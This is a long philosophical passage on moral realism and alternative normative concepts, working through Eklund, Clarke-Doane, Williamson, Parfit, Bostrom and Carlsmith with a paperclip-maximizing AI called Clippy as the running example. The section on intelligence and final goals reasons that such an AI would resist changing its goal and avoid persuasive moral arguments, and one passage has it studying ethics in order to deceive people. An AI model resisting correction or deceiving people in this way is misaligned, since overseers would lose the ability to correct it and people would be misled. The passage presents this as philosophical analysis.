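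Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons introduced a moral version of the case in 1991, and Clarke-Doane (2024) quotes their 1992 description of it in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*. Suppose that a property described by some consequentialist theory regulates our use of moral words, so that it depends on the results of our acts. On Moral Twin Earth, people use the same words in much the same way, but the property that regulates their use is described by a deontological theory, which forbids some acts even when they would have the best results. An Earthling says it would be right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it would be wrong.

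On Boyd's theory, both can be saying something true about different properties, so they don't disagree, just as the two speakers didn't disagree about water. But they do seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that the theory is wrong about what moral words mean.

The intuition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two speakers want incompatible things done, and that clash could feel like a disagreement about the facts even if their words refer to different properties. Boyd also considered such communities and was untroubled. He wrote that what each community investigated would still be independent of its theories and beliefs. Only the choice of which property to call "good" would depend on the community, as it does with any word. This is a fair defence of his claim to be a realist, but it doesn't help someone who has learned both languages decide whether to kill the one.

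### A community with another "ought"

Horgan and Timmons were attacking one theory of what moral words refer to, but Matti Eklund turned cases of this kind into a problem for realists in general in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community that speaks a language much like English and uses the word "ought" as we do, to decide what to do and to criticize each other, but whose "ought" applies to different acts. Philosophers write their concept as ought*. In *The Normative Pluriverse* (2020), Eklund calls the part a concept plays in deciding how to act its normative role. Ought and ought* therefore have the same normative role but apply to different acts.

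The paperclip maximizers with the word "clight" could be a community like this. When the child falls into the machinery, Clippy ought to stop the line but ought* to keep it running. The bystander and Clippy can each know both truths.

McPherson's review of Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, which has the same title, describes an argument with Bad Guy, a character of Eklund's who does terrible things that fit his own community's concepts perfectly. You tell him that he ought not to have done what he did, and he replies, correctly, that he did what he ought* to have done. You say he had strong reasons to act differently, and he says he had stronger reasons* to act as he did. He can match every criticism you make, and neither of you has said anything false. McPherson calls this symmetry alarming.

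A realist can accept the symmetry. If realism requires only that some normative claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, there can be objective truths both about what one ought to do and about what one ought* to do. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, calls realism in this weak sense mere realism. Many realists, whom Eklund calls ardent realists, seem to want more. They think that reality itself favours some ways of acting, so that a person who follows ought* has gone wrong even if she is never mistaken about what she ought* to do. A person who asks whether doing right is *really* better also seems to hope that ardent realism is true.

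Her hope is hard to put into words. She might ask which of the two concepts we ought to use. The answer is trivial, because we ought to use the concept that picks out what we ought to do. But Clippy's people can say just as truly that one ought* to use ought*. To avoid favouring either side, she might ask which concept is simpler, older, or more widely used. Those questions have neutral answers, but they are not what she wanted to know, and she would need ought or ought* to decide how much simplicity, age, or popularity matters. Asking which ordering to adopt led to a similar problem in Yudkowsky's regress of standards, and Eklund has shown that the problem also affects people who believe in irreducible normative facts.

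One possible response is that there is a further fact about which concept is right, but that nobody could state it or even think it. Eklund mentions this response for completeness and finds it rather desperate.

### Whether a word's role fixes what it refers to

In his 2017 book, Eklund suggests that the ardent realist's best hope is to deny that such a community could exist. Perhaps any concept with the normative role of "ought" must refer to the same property, whoever uses it.

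The word "and" shows how this might work. Anyone who uses "and" correctly will infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, and will infer each of P and Q from "P and Q". These rules allow the word only one meaning, so if another community had a word governed by the same rules, it would also mean "and". If "ought" were like this, the paperclip maximizers' "ought" would mean the same as ours, and either they or we would be wrong about which acts it applies to, though the argument doesn't show which.

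But some of the rules for "and" govern when you may use it, whereas the normative role of "ought" is mostly about what you do after applying it. If you conclude that you ought to stop the line, you will normally stop it. This gives you no rule for reaching that conclusion, and it is hard to see how it could determine which acts "ought" applies to. The best-known theories of reference also add to the role. Boyd adds the causes of people's usage, and Jackson adds the moral beliefs people share.

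Even if the role did fix the reference, concepts with slightly different roles could cause the same problem. *How to choose normative concepts* (Lau 2022) gives the example of a concept like blame that goes with a somewhat different pattern of feelings and behaviour. A more exotic community might have no concept that matched "ought" or "blame", yet still have a complete system for deciding how to live. We could then ask whether to use its system or ours, and would have the same difficulty stating what we were asking.

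R. M. Hare's moral theory illustrates the trade-off. Hare thought that moral judgements prescribe actions, apply to everyone in the same situation and override other considerations, and he tried to derive a kind of consequentialism from these features. If the derivation works, the role of moral words determines which acts are right. But the role has to be quite specific to do this, and a critic can ask why anyone should make judgements with those three features instead of others.

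### Why having no rivals is not enough

McPherson thinks fixing the reference wouldn't give ardent realists what they want anyway. He imagines a word governed by the rules for "and" until a certain date and by the rules for "or" from then on. These rules completely determine the word's meaning, so no other community could use the same rules and mean something else, but nobody would conclude that reality favours this word.

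Lau makes a similar point by imagining a deity who, on a whim, prevents us from using any normative concepts other than our own. We would have no rival concepts to worry about, but we wouldn't think the deity's whim had shown ours to be the right ones. Lau also reports Eklund's joke that being the only person ever to have sung a song you wrote doesn't make your performance any good.

McPherson's own solution is to appeal to the properties themselves. He says it is enough for ardent realism if three things are true:

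- Some ways of acting have properties with real normative authority in their favour.
- No competing way of acting has such a property.
- The favoured ways of acting do not also have an authoritative property that counts against them.

Eklund had considered this kind of answer. His Bad Guy replies that his own acts have normative* properties, and asks what makes being normative better than being normative*. McPherson answers that an authoritative property just is one that is objectively set apart from its rivals, so to say that nothing sets it apart is to say that there are no authoritative properties. That may be right, but it is the sceptical view that realists have always faced, and Eklund's community adds nothing to it.

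This shows that ardent realism makes sense if the idea of authority does. The bystander still can't tell from this whether the child's life or the paperclips have the property, and Clippy could make McPherson's three claims on behalf of paperclips. McPherson can reply that Clippy would be wrong, because the dispute was about what is true, not about who could convince whom. But the ardent realist's phrase "reality favours" was a metaphor that needed explaining, and anyone who didn't understand it may not understand "objectively set apart" either.

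Lau therefore asks whether we could define what it is for a normative concept to be privileged, in the way that defining water as H₂O tells us what water is and not just what the word means. Chemists could test that definition by passing an electric current through water, getting hydrogen and oxygen, and checking the result against what they already knew about water. We have no comparable way of recognizing privilege. If we say that the privileged concepts are the ones we ought to use, we are relying on the concept we wanted to test. If we say that they are the ones human communities can't do without, we have to explain why that makes them the right ones. Lau doesn't think this proves that there is no good definition, but he isn't hopeful about finding one.

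He also thinks that a definition would leave a practical question open. Suppose everyone agreed that ought is privileged and ought* isn't. That might settle which one to use for someone whose aim was to use the privileged concept, just as learning that there is ice cream in the fridge settles what to do for someone who wants ice cream. But it would do so only because of what the person already wants, and an ardent realist believes that it should settle the matter whatever the person wants. The realist could look instead for an aim that all action shares. Philosophers have proposed at least six, but Lau doubts that any of them has much to do with whether a concept is privileged.

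### Clarke-Doane's argument from geometry

Justin Clarke-Doane, a Columbia philosopher who also works on mathematics, thinks that no fact could settle the practical question. Clarke-Doane's *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* compares ethics with a dispute about parallel lines. Suppose a straight line crosses two others, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees. Euclid assumed that the two lines must meet on that side if extended far enough. This assumption, the parallel postulate, is true in Euclid's geometry and false in hyperbolic geometry, which is consistent if Euclid's is.

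Physicists can investigate which geometry describes the space we live in, but in pure mathematics nobody now asks which geometry is true. Euclid's postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic lines, so two geometers who seemed to disagree can each be right about a different kind of line. Clarke-Doane is a pluralist about most of mathematics, which means he thinks other disputes about axioms are similar. For example, some mathematicians accept the axiom of choice, which is about sets. If there are also set-like things, "shmets", of which the axiom is false, then mathematicians who reject it could have true beliefs about shmets.

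Pluralism helps explain how people can have reliable beliefs about mathematical objects, which they cannot see or touch. If every consistent theory is true of something, it would be hard for a consistent theory to be false. In Clarke-Doane's paper, the philosopher JC Beall compares this to enlarging a target that you have trouble hitting. A moral realist might hope to escape Street's Darwinian dilemma in the same way. Any consistent values that evolution had given us would have been true of some property, so it would not be a lucky accident that our beliefs were true.

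This is a problem because we have to act. Suppose we ought₁ to kill one person to save five, and we ought₂ not to. Both claims are true, but we still have to either kill the person or not. The geometers faced no such choice, since each could study a different kind of line. Learning that the English word "ought" refers to ought₁ doesn't help. Even if an all-knowing expert on language told you what your words mean, you could still wonder whether to kill the person.

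Clarke-Doane concludes that even complete knowledge of the normative facts would not settle what to do. He thinks you could know that an act was good, and that you ought to do it, and still wonder whether to do it. He calls this the new open question argument. Moore's original argument was that you could know everything about an act in non-normative terms and still wonder whether it was good.

Clarke-Doane's argument requires only that we can imagine finding out that pluralism is true. He also gives a version that relies on the logical rule that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when we add more. So if knowing that we ought to kill the one were enough to settle whether to do it, it would still be enough when we also knew that we ought* not to. He thinks it wouldn't be enough then, and so it isn't enough without the added knowledge either.

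This version is less convincing than the original. The rule holds for proofs but not for ordinary evidence. A wet street may settle that it has rained, until you learn that a street-cleaning truck has just gone by. Knowing what you ought to do might settle a decision in this weaker way, and learning about ought* might then reopen it.

### Arithmetic and the factory

Yudkowsky compares rightness with the number six, whereas Clarke-Doane compares morality with geometry. In his replies to his critics, Clarke-Doane defends the view that there is a single correct arithmetic, even though there are many geometries and many kinds of set. One reason is that pluralists say every consistent theory is true of something, so they need there to be a fact about which theories are consistent, and facts about consistency are closely tied to facts about whole numbers.

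The fact that there is only one correct arithmetic doesn't show that rightness is unique too. The bystander's function B, which counts children, and Clippy's function C, which counts paperclips, both use the same arithmetic, and it gives each function a definite result. The two functions are like two geometries, since neither ranking contradicts the other.

Yudkowsky would accept this, since he says much the same about humans and Babyeaters. So the comparison with arithmetic supports his claim that moral questions can have definite answers that nobody invented, but not the idea that the bystander's ordering is special. A comparison with a different part of mathematics wouldn't support that idea either.

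Ramon Das has objected that mathematics and morality are more alike than Clarke-Doane allows. Pluralism about sets leaves open which kind of set mathematicians should study, just as pluralism about "ought" leaves open which "ought" people should follow. Clarke-Doane agrees but says that this matters more in ethics. Nobody expected facts about sets to settle what anyone should do. People look for facts about what they ought to do mainly so that they can act on them, and the facts don't serve that purpose if they can't settle what to do.

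### Eklund's criticism

Eklund agrees that rival concepts are a serious problem, but thinks Clarke-Doane has described it badly. Clarke-Doane has said that, for a pluralist, the view that we ought to do something and the view that we ought not to do it are equally true. The two views aren't equally true, because they use the same "ought" and contradict each other. The pluralist believes that we ought to do it and ought* not to, where "ought*" expresses a rival concept. Someone could answer that she wants to do what she ought to do and doesn't care what else is true.

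The mere existence of another property shouldn't worry the moral realist. Eklund defines ought+ so that you ought+ to do whatever you ought to do, except help someone cross the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but it gives nobody a reason to reconsider helping on a Thursday. Similarly, an act can obviously both maximize happiness and obey certain rules. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree about this and still argue about which property is rightness.

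Eklund thinks the rivals are worrying only if they could have the same normative role as "ought". This role must be part of what the word means. If utilitarians used "maximizes happiness" to decide how to act, the phrase would guide their actions only because they believed that maximizing happiness was right. So the "clight" of the paperclip maximizers is a real rival only if guiding action is part of its meaning. If it is just their name for something they like, the bystander has no more reason to worry about it than about ought+.

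Eklund also asks what Clarke-Doane means when he says that facts don't "settle" a decision. If he means that a person can know what she ought to do and have no motivation to do it, many philosophers already believe this. If he means that this knowledge isn't the last step in her reasoning, he may be wrong, since "I ought to stop the line" could be the last step. If he means that the facts don't *properly* settle the decision, he is using a normative word. We can say that facts about what we ought to do are what ought to settle it, and Clippy's people can say the same with "ought*".

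Clarke-Doane says that the remaining question is what to do. But if "ought" can have a rival, "what to do" might have one too. Eklund thinks the only way to rule this out is to treat the answer as an actual decision. Nobody can both stop the line and leave it running, so there can't be a second decision alongside the first. On that reading, the conclusion is that believing you ought to do something is different from deciding to do it, which most realists can accept.

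Clarke-Doane also describes practical questions as objective because they need one answer. Eklund points out that needing one answer is different from having one *correct* answer. The bystander could decide by tossing a coin, but that wouldn't make the chosen act right.

Sharon Berry's *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, a review of Clarke-Doane's 2020 book, raises a related doubt. Perhaps anyone who understands "ought" and sincerely accepts that she ought to do something already intends to do it, unless she is conflicted or weak-willed. Learning about an alien practice might make her reconsider whether she ought to do it, but she wouldn't be choosing between ought and ought*. This seems right about many ordinary decisions. Clarke-Doane could reply that someone fluent in both languages might be pulled in two directions, and Berry's point gives her no way to decide between them.

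### Williamson and the cheapness of realism

The debate continued after Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Good as Usual* in 2025. Williamson thinks that philosophers have treated value as more mysterious than it is. He believes that we often state truths about what is good or right, that these truths don't depend on our minds, and that we know many of them. He also believes that nearly any meaningful description picks out a property, and so, unsurprisingly, words like "good" do too. Realism about value then follows from his general views about language and properties.

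Street had argued that if two communities use "good" for different properties, as in cases like Moral Twin Earth, no independent standard makes either use better. Clarke-Doane reports Williamson's reply that both communities may still be stating mind-independent truths, just different ones. Williamson adds that one community's word may mark a more natural distinction than the other's, as "made of copper" does compared with "made of copper or owned by a dentist". The two communities could disagree about which word marks the more natural distinction, much as scientists can disagree about how to classify things.

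At a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 2026, Clarke-Doane agreed with most of this. He accepted that realism in Williamson's sense is true and even easy to establish, but said it doesn't give realists everything they have wanted. He imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who has learned both moral languages and knows every truth that can be stated in either. She knows that she ought to kill the one person, and that she ought to be guided by what she ought to do. She also knows that, in the Twin Earth sense of "ought", she ought not to kill the person and ought to be guided by that sense. She still has to decide what to do, even though she has all the knowledge Williamson could offer her.

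Clarke-Doane uses an example from Eklund to consider whether naturalness could help the realist. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and all the foods one community likes contain a particular chemical element. That community's word may mark a more natural distinction, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste. If "natural" instead means something like "worth using", the other community will have its own version of "natural" too. Dasgupta had already made a similar argument against relying on naturalness.

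Williamson could give up his generous view of properties and say that only one property of the relevant kind exists. Clarke-Doane thinks the visitor could still ask whether to pay attention to it. Jackson and Gibbard had doubted whether anyone needs to consult such a property before helping people, and Clarke-Doane says the visitor should help a drowning child even if, impossibly, helping wasn't good.

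A better reply for a defender of Williamson is that perhaps knowing what you ought to do just is having settled what to do, so there is nothing left to ask. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If settling is a factual relation between knowledge and action, it has a rival too, and we can ask which relation to care about. If it is a kind of commitment, then a commitment settles the matter rather than a fact. The first half of this dilemma is weak. If settling means only that the visitor has stopped wondering what to do, that is an ordinary psychological fact, and the existence of another relation needn't make her start wondering again. If settling means that she was right to stop, Clarke-Doane faces Eklund's problem of saying what "right" means here.

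Williamson could also accept the second half. He thinks knowledge about value is like other knowledge, and no other knowledge makes our decisions for us. A doctor can know which drug will cure a patient and still have to decide whether to prescribe it. On this view, the difference Clarke-Doane has found between knowing and deciding exists for all knowledge and is not a defect in realism. Clarke-Doane's argument is still a serious objection to realists who promised more, including those who say that normative facts are special because they resolve deliberation.

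### Whether expressivists escape

Clarke-Doane thinks that some expressivists avoid the problem. If judging that you ought to stop the line is the same as deciding to stop it, you can't make the judgement and then wonder whether to act on it. Other philosophers go further and suggest that expressivism could give ardent realists what they want. Eklund argues in his 2026 paper that expressivism gives them no special help.

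Expressivists like Blackburn can say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. But Eklund's problem arises even for people who already accept such claims, so being entitled to make them doesn't solve it. Gibbard's theory may show that anyone who plans needs a concept for settling what to do. The bystander and Clippy both have such a concept, but it doesn't follow that it applies to the same acts for everybody.

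A more technical suggestion starts from the idea that calling a claim true just repeats it. Suppose the bystander uses both "ought" and "ought*" to express approval. She will then call "Clippy ought* to stop the line" true whenever she approves of Clippy's stopping the line, so the two words will seem to apply to the same acts. Eklund replies that they seem to do so only because she uses both words to express one attitude. Clippy could use both words to approve of keeping the line running, and nothing would show that reality supports either of them over the other.

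Camil Golub argued in 2022 that we can ignore rival concepts that don't compete with ours. If they do compete, we can use ordinary moral argument to show that our claims are true and the other community's are false. Golub says that this amounts to showing that normative reality favours our use of "ought". Eklund asks what would make our claims true and theirs false. If the answer is that the world is that way, realists can say it too. If the answer is that the role of "ought" fixes what it refers to, it repeats the proposal about reference and has all the same difficulties.

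Expressivism could have a more modest use. On this use, ordinary claims about what we ought to do state facts, and only the question of what to do calls for a decision. This would explain why something still seems to be missing once we know what we ought to do and what we ought* to do. We still have to decide, though there is no fact left to discover. Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg both favour a view like this. It makes sense of the bystander's position at the factory, but it gives up the idea that reality favours her choice. Eklund suspects that ardent realism has no reasonable defence, and says he may himself hold that the supposed further question is an illusion.

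### What would settle the dispute

A better theory of reference could resolve the part of the dispute that is about language. A proof that every concept with the role of "ought" refers to the same property would show that Eklund's community is impossible, though it would also have to cover concepts with slightly different roles, or the problem would return. Ardent realists would then know that they and the paperclip maximizers could not both be right about what one ought to do. But the realists would still have to show that reality favours the concept they share, since McPherson's and Lau's examples suggest that having no rivals isn't enough.

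To show that, they would need an account of what it is for reality to favour a concept, and a way to check whether it does without relying on ought or ought*. Nobody has offered one. Clarke-Doane also needs to explain what it would be for a fact to settle a decision. If it only means motivating a person, most realists can agree with him that facts need not do it. If it is something only a decision could do, no theory of the facts could pass his test, so realism's failure to pass is no criticism of it.

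Lau thinks a realist could reasonably leave these demands unmet. Every argument has to start somewhere, and people believe in the physical world without being able to convince a determined sceptic. An ardent realist could likewise trust concepts that have served people well and survived criticism, and insist that they are the right ones, though she would be relying on those same concepts to judge that they had served people well. Lau favours this position, but he also takes seriously a less ardent realism that accepts the moral truths without claiming that reality itself makes our way of describing them the right one.

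## Whether a fully informed paperclip maximizer would be mistaken

A realist who doubts that reality favours our concepts may still want to say that Clippy is making a mistake. Suppose Clippy has learned everything. It knows all of physics, it knows exactly what the rollers will feel like to the child, and it has read and understood the whole of moral philosophy. People who think this would make a difference may be making any of three claims:

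- Knowledge: Clippy would know that it is right to stop the line.
- Motivation: knowing this would move Clippy to stop it.
- Error: if Clippy knew this and kept the line running, it would be making a mistake.

Each claim could be true without the next. On Yudkowsky's view, for example, Clippy would have the knowledge without the motivation.

The motivation claim could likewise be true without the error claim. People tend to yawn when they see someone else yawn, but a person who doesn't has made no mistake. If Clippy's makers had wired it to want whatever it learned was right, moral knowledge would change what it did. A machine built without that wiring would behave differently, but we would need a further argument to show that it was mistaken.

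Nor does the error claim depend on the motivation claim, since non-naturalists think that Clippy would be wrong even if nothing could move it.

The answer also depends on whether "everything" includes the moral truths. If it does, Clippy knows them by stipulation, provided there are any. If it includes only the non-moral facts, someone has to explain how Clippy would get from those to the moral truths.

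### Intelligence and final goals

The best-known reason for thinking that Clippy would keep its goal is the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that an agent could exist with almost any combination of intelligence and final goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

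Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, though that view would support it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, Clippy might have a desire for paperclips strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to our beliefs and desires.

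Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully comprehended them. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, he says, because an agent could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to comprehend them.

This makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also means we can infer less from it about a *fully informed* Clippy than people often suppose, because an agent without the faculty for comprehending moral facts would not have learned everything. The thesis also doesn't address whether Clippy would be mistaken. Bostrom is trying to predict what different systems would do, and he sets aside whether their behaviour would be rational or justified in any richer sense.

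Bostrom gives a reason to expect Clippy to resist a change of goal. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later. If Clippy expected a moral argument to make it care about children, it would also expect to make fewer paperclips afterwards, so it would have a reason to avoid the argument. Bostrom describes exceptions. For example, Clippy might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to trade. But it would do this to make more paperclips, not because it had discovered that paperclips were unimportant.

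### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one who feels it, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. Parfit still thinks his preference is irrational.

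Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue from this case that Clippy would change its goal. They say a fully rational hedonist would see that pain is just as bad on a Tuesday and would begin to care about it. Likewise, a sufficiently intelligent Clippy would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Clippy would have to know calculus and many other abstract truths to run its factory, so these critics think it would be odd if it failed to grasp only the moral ones. It would also study moral philosophy closely, if only to deceive people, and they find it hard to believe that it would never apply what it learned to its own goal.

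This argument uses Parfit's example for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Parfit gave the hedonist no false beliefs and made him a perfectly good planner, because he wanted an example of a preference that is irrational without resting on a factual mistake. If the example works, it supports the error claim, but it gives no reason to think that more intelligence would change the hedonist's preference. Bostrom uses the same hedonist to illustrate how someone could be highly intelligent and still fall short of what "objective reason" requires. The critics can reply that a *fully rational* hedonist would change, but that makes caring about the right things part of what "rational" means, and Clippy's engineering skill doesn't show that it is rational in that sense.

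The comparison with calculus has a similar weakness. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but denies one of its theorems contradicts himself, and careful reasoning could reveal the contradiction. Nobody has found a contradiction in wanting only paperclips. Reasoning can make Clippy's outlook more coherent, but if several outlooks are fully coherent, Clippy may end up with one that we would find appalling.

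Even if the hedonist's indifference is irrational, it differs from Clippy's. The hedonist already cares about his pain on six days of the week, so he seems to be making an arbitrary exception. Clippy has no concern for pain, so its indifference makes no such exception.

Street denies that the hedonist has to be irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* reports that she distinguishes two ways of imagining him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday and tries to undo it. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, almost as though a different agent took over his body every week. In the second, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street thinks this man, pictured in detail, is more like a monk who can detach himself from the pain of hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it as we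 would, so his choice looks less foolish.

Chappell objects that the second man has an ordinary preference. He wants his pains on days when they won't make him suffer, and his odd constitution makes those days Tuesdays. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such, Chappell offers him a choice. A machine will give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks the intense suffering, Chappell thinks his preference is as irrational as it first seemed.

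This is a fair criticism of the monk comparison. But Street could still say that someone might choose the intense suffering without being mistaken, as she says of the coherent Caligula. Chappell has shown what they disagree about, but otherwise he relies on the intuition that such a choice is crazy.

An intermediate position appears in the comments on *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (exapologist 2013). A reader notes that Street separates moral reasons from what a person has reason to do overall, and suggests that a follower of hers might therefore hold that truths about overall reasons depend on people's attitudes but moral truths do not. Clippy's conduct would then be wrong whatever anyone thought of it, but Clippy would have no reason to stop and so would not be making a mistake.

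### Learning from pleasure

Parfit's case leaves open how Clippy would come to know that anything besides paperclips matters. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), thinks Clippy could learn this from its own experience, if it has any. He argues that you learn that pleasure is good by attending to what it is like, in the same way that you learn a sound has volume by attending to what hearing it is like. He thinks we should trust introspection here because it is reliable about other features of experience, just as Galileo could trust what his telescope showed in the sky because it had worked on distant objects on Earth.

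Sinhababu thinks no other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable on its own. People in different eras have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible, so whatever produced their beliefs must have produced many false ones. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

A Clippy that could feel pleasure might therefore learn that its own pleasure was good and infer that the child's was too. But a sceptic can accept that pleasure *feels* good and still ask how introspection shows that it *is* good. Plenty of people feel pleasure and deny that there are any moral facts, though nobody who hears a loud sound denies that it sounds loud.

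Sinhababu answers with a second argument, about what "good" means. He proposes that something is good if it should please every possible being that has pleasant and unpleasant feelings and takes those feelings to represent the world. He uses "should" in the sense of accuracy, as in "you should see a triangle when a triangle is in front of you." Different beings take pleasure in very different things, so if a feeling were accurate whenever its usual cause was present, nothing would be good for all of them. He suggests instead that a feeling is accurate when it is the same as its object, as a quotation is accurate when it matches the original words. On this account, pleasure accurately represents pleasure for every being that feels it.

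On Sinhababu's account, a Clippy that took delight in paperclips would be making a kind of error, because it would be misrepresenting them. But feelings in general don't seem to be accurate because they match their objects. My fear of a tiger seems accurate if the tiger is dangerous, whether or not the tiger is afraid too. Also, a Clippy with no feelings would misrepresent nothing, so it would not be making this error.

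Sinhababu also denies that moral beliefs motivate anyone by themselves. He points out that people go on eating meat while believing that it wrongfully harms animals. So even if Clippy's delight was inaccurate and Clippy knew that the child's pain was bad, he would not expect this knowledge to make Clippy stop the production line unless it also had a suitable desire.

### The little gray man and the Tortoise

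Some people conclude that if no discovery or argument would move Clippy, there is no truth for it to miss. Yudkowsky agrees that no argument would move every possible mind. His reasoning in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* is that every mind is a physical system, so accepting an argument is a physical event. If a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when a mind accepts an argument, the mind's makers could have put a trapdoor under the transistor, with a little gray man who climbs out at that moment and changes the output to −3 volts. So for any argument, there is a possible mind that rejects it.

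Yudkowsky applies the same point to evidence. Suppose you draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's standard rule gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7, that the next ball will be red. Another mind could obey the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7, because it began with different assumptions about the barrel. We could not avoid this by finding a mind with no assumptions. Yudkowsky says that taking away everything a mind starts with would leave a rock, not a perfectly impartial philosopher.

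Defenders of universal arguments can fairly object to the gray man example, because they presumably mean arguments that would convince every *rational* mind, and a mind with a saboteur under its transistor isn't rational. But they then have to define rationality without simply requiring a rational mind to accept the argument.

Lewis Carroll had shown in 1895 that even logic can't compel a listener who refuses to cooperate. In his short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles offers the Tortoise an argument from geometry:

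- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept a premise C, that if A and B are true, then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and still won't accept Z. Achilles then needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, then Z must be true, and then another. He never reaches the end, because each time the Tortoise adds the new premise to its beliefs without drawing any conclusion from them.

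Z follows from A and B whether or not the Tortoise accepts that it does. If Clippy's refusal to be persuaded showed that no moral claim is true, then by the same reasoning the Tortoise's refusal would show that nothing follows from anything. So an argument can be sound even if some mind rejects it.

This answers one objection to moral truth but gives no positive reason to believe in it. Clippy also differs from the Tortoise, because it ignores morality and still succeeds at making paperclips. A creature that never drew any conclusions could not make plans, and a gambler who always expected the opposite of what the evidence suggested would soon lose his money. Both would fail by standards they could hardly avoid having.

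The dialogue also suggests why more moral premises would not help the bystander. Suppose Clippy accepts that it ought to stop the line. The bystander then tells it that it ought to do what it ought to do. Clippy accepts this too and goes on making paperclips. Achilles kept giving the Tortoise new beliefs, but the Tortoise lacked a readiness to infer. If caring about the child is also a readiness to respond rather than another belief, then Clippy could accept every truth the bystander could state and still not care about the child.

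### Could it be that we should maximize helium?

Carlsmith also asks whether we, rather than Clippy, might be the ones missing something. Perhaps we should maximize the amount of helium in the universe, though nothing about helium would ever appeal to us. He imagines aliens who are appalled that we waste our time on games and love instead of making helium. We study their proof that we should make it, find no flaw, and understand everything there is to understand, but we still don't care. Perhaps some people would start making helium out of duty, or try to raise their children to like it.

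Carlsmith uses the example to compare three views. "Should" here covers everything that bears on a decision, and not only morality.

| | Externalist realism | Internalist realism | Internalist anti-realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what you should do depend on what you value? | No | No | Yes |
| Would full understanding bring your values into line with what you should do? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
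| What should Clippy do? | Promote flourishing, or whatever else really matters | Promote flourishing, or whatever else really matters | Make paperclips |
| What would Clippy want after ideal reflection? | Paperclips | Flourishing, or whatever else really matters | Paperclips |

Externalist realists accept the error claim and reject the motivation claim, at least for Clippy. On their view, we might be in Clippy's position too, making a mistake that full information wouldn't move us to correct. Internalist realists accept both claims, and Carlsmith thinks this is what many people hope for from realism. They think anyone who fully saw what was good would love it, so if helium mattered most, the aliens could eventually get us to see its appeal. Carlsmith objects that nobody has explained how learning a fact could change what a mind cares about, regardless of what it cared about before. Internalist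 anti-realists avoid this problem because they think your values determine what you should do, but they have to say that Clippy should make paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks the distinction between externalist realism and the two internalist views matters more than the one between realism and anti-realism, which most philosophers would treat as the main one. He imagines waking up after death in a cage in Hell, where demons tell him that his punishment is just and that he should not try to escape, but he can't see that it is just. If either internalist view is true, he can be sure that a wiser version of himself would wholeheartedly endorse whatever he should do, whether that is to submit or to resist. If externalist realism is true, it might be right for him to submit even though he could never understand why, however wise he became.

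Chappell defends externalist realism in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021). He thinks it isn't really possible that helium is the ultimate good. Non-naturalists believe the basic truths about what matters are necessary, so if helium doesn't matter in itself, it could not have mattered. They also think people can know these truths by reflection. Chappell says that unless we are sceptics about all normative knowledge, we already know that pain is bad and that helium is not the ultimate good. He therefore thinks it is misleading to say that what we should do "could be anything".

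An internalist can also rule out helium by saying that we would never come to want it. Chappell thinks this is the wrong reason, because some fool might want nothing but helium even after ideal reflection, and we should be able to say that he is mistaken. He thinks a better reason is that people matter and helium doesn't. He also thinks we should allow for smaller errors in ideal reflection. He gives some credence to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, although he is nearly certain that he would not accept it even after ideal reflection. If prioritarianism is true, his idealized self is slightly wrong. Internalists can't allow for this, because they think ideal reflection always leads to the right answer.

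The reply works against someone who infers from the definition of realism that anything might turn out to be valuable, but it is weaker against someone who worries about her own reliability. She can be wrong about a necessary truth, just as she can misremember a theorem that could not have been otherwise. Chappell accepts that normative reality might completely baffle others, but thinks we can know that it doesn't baffle us. That assumes we began with roughly the right convictions, which Street's Darwinian dilemma calls into question.

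### Whether moral knowledge moves people

The motivation claim is partly about psychology, and people with psychopathy seem to provide a test of it. They show little guilt or concern for others, but many can say which acts are wrong. If they really know this and have no motivation to act on it, then moral knowledge doesn't motivate everyone who has it.

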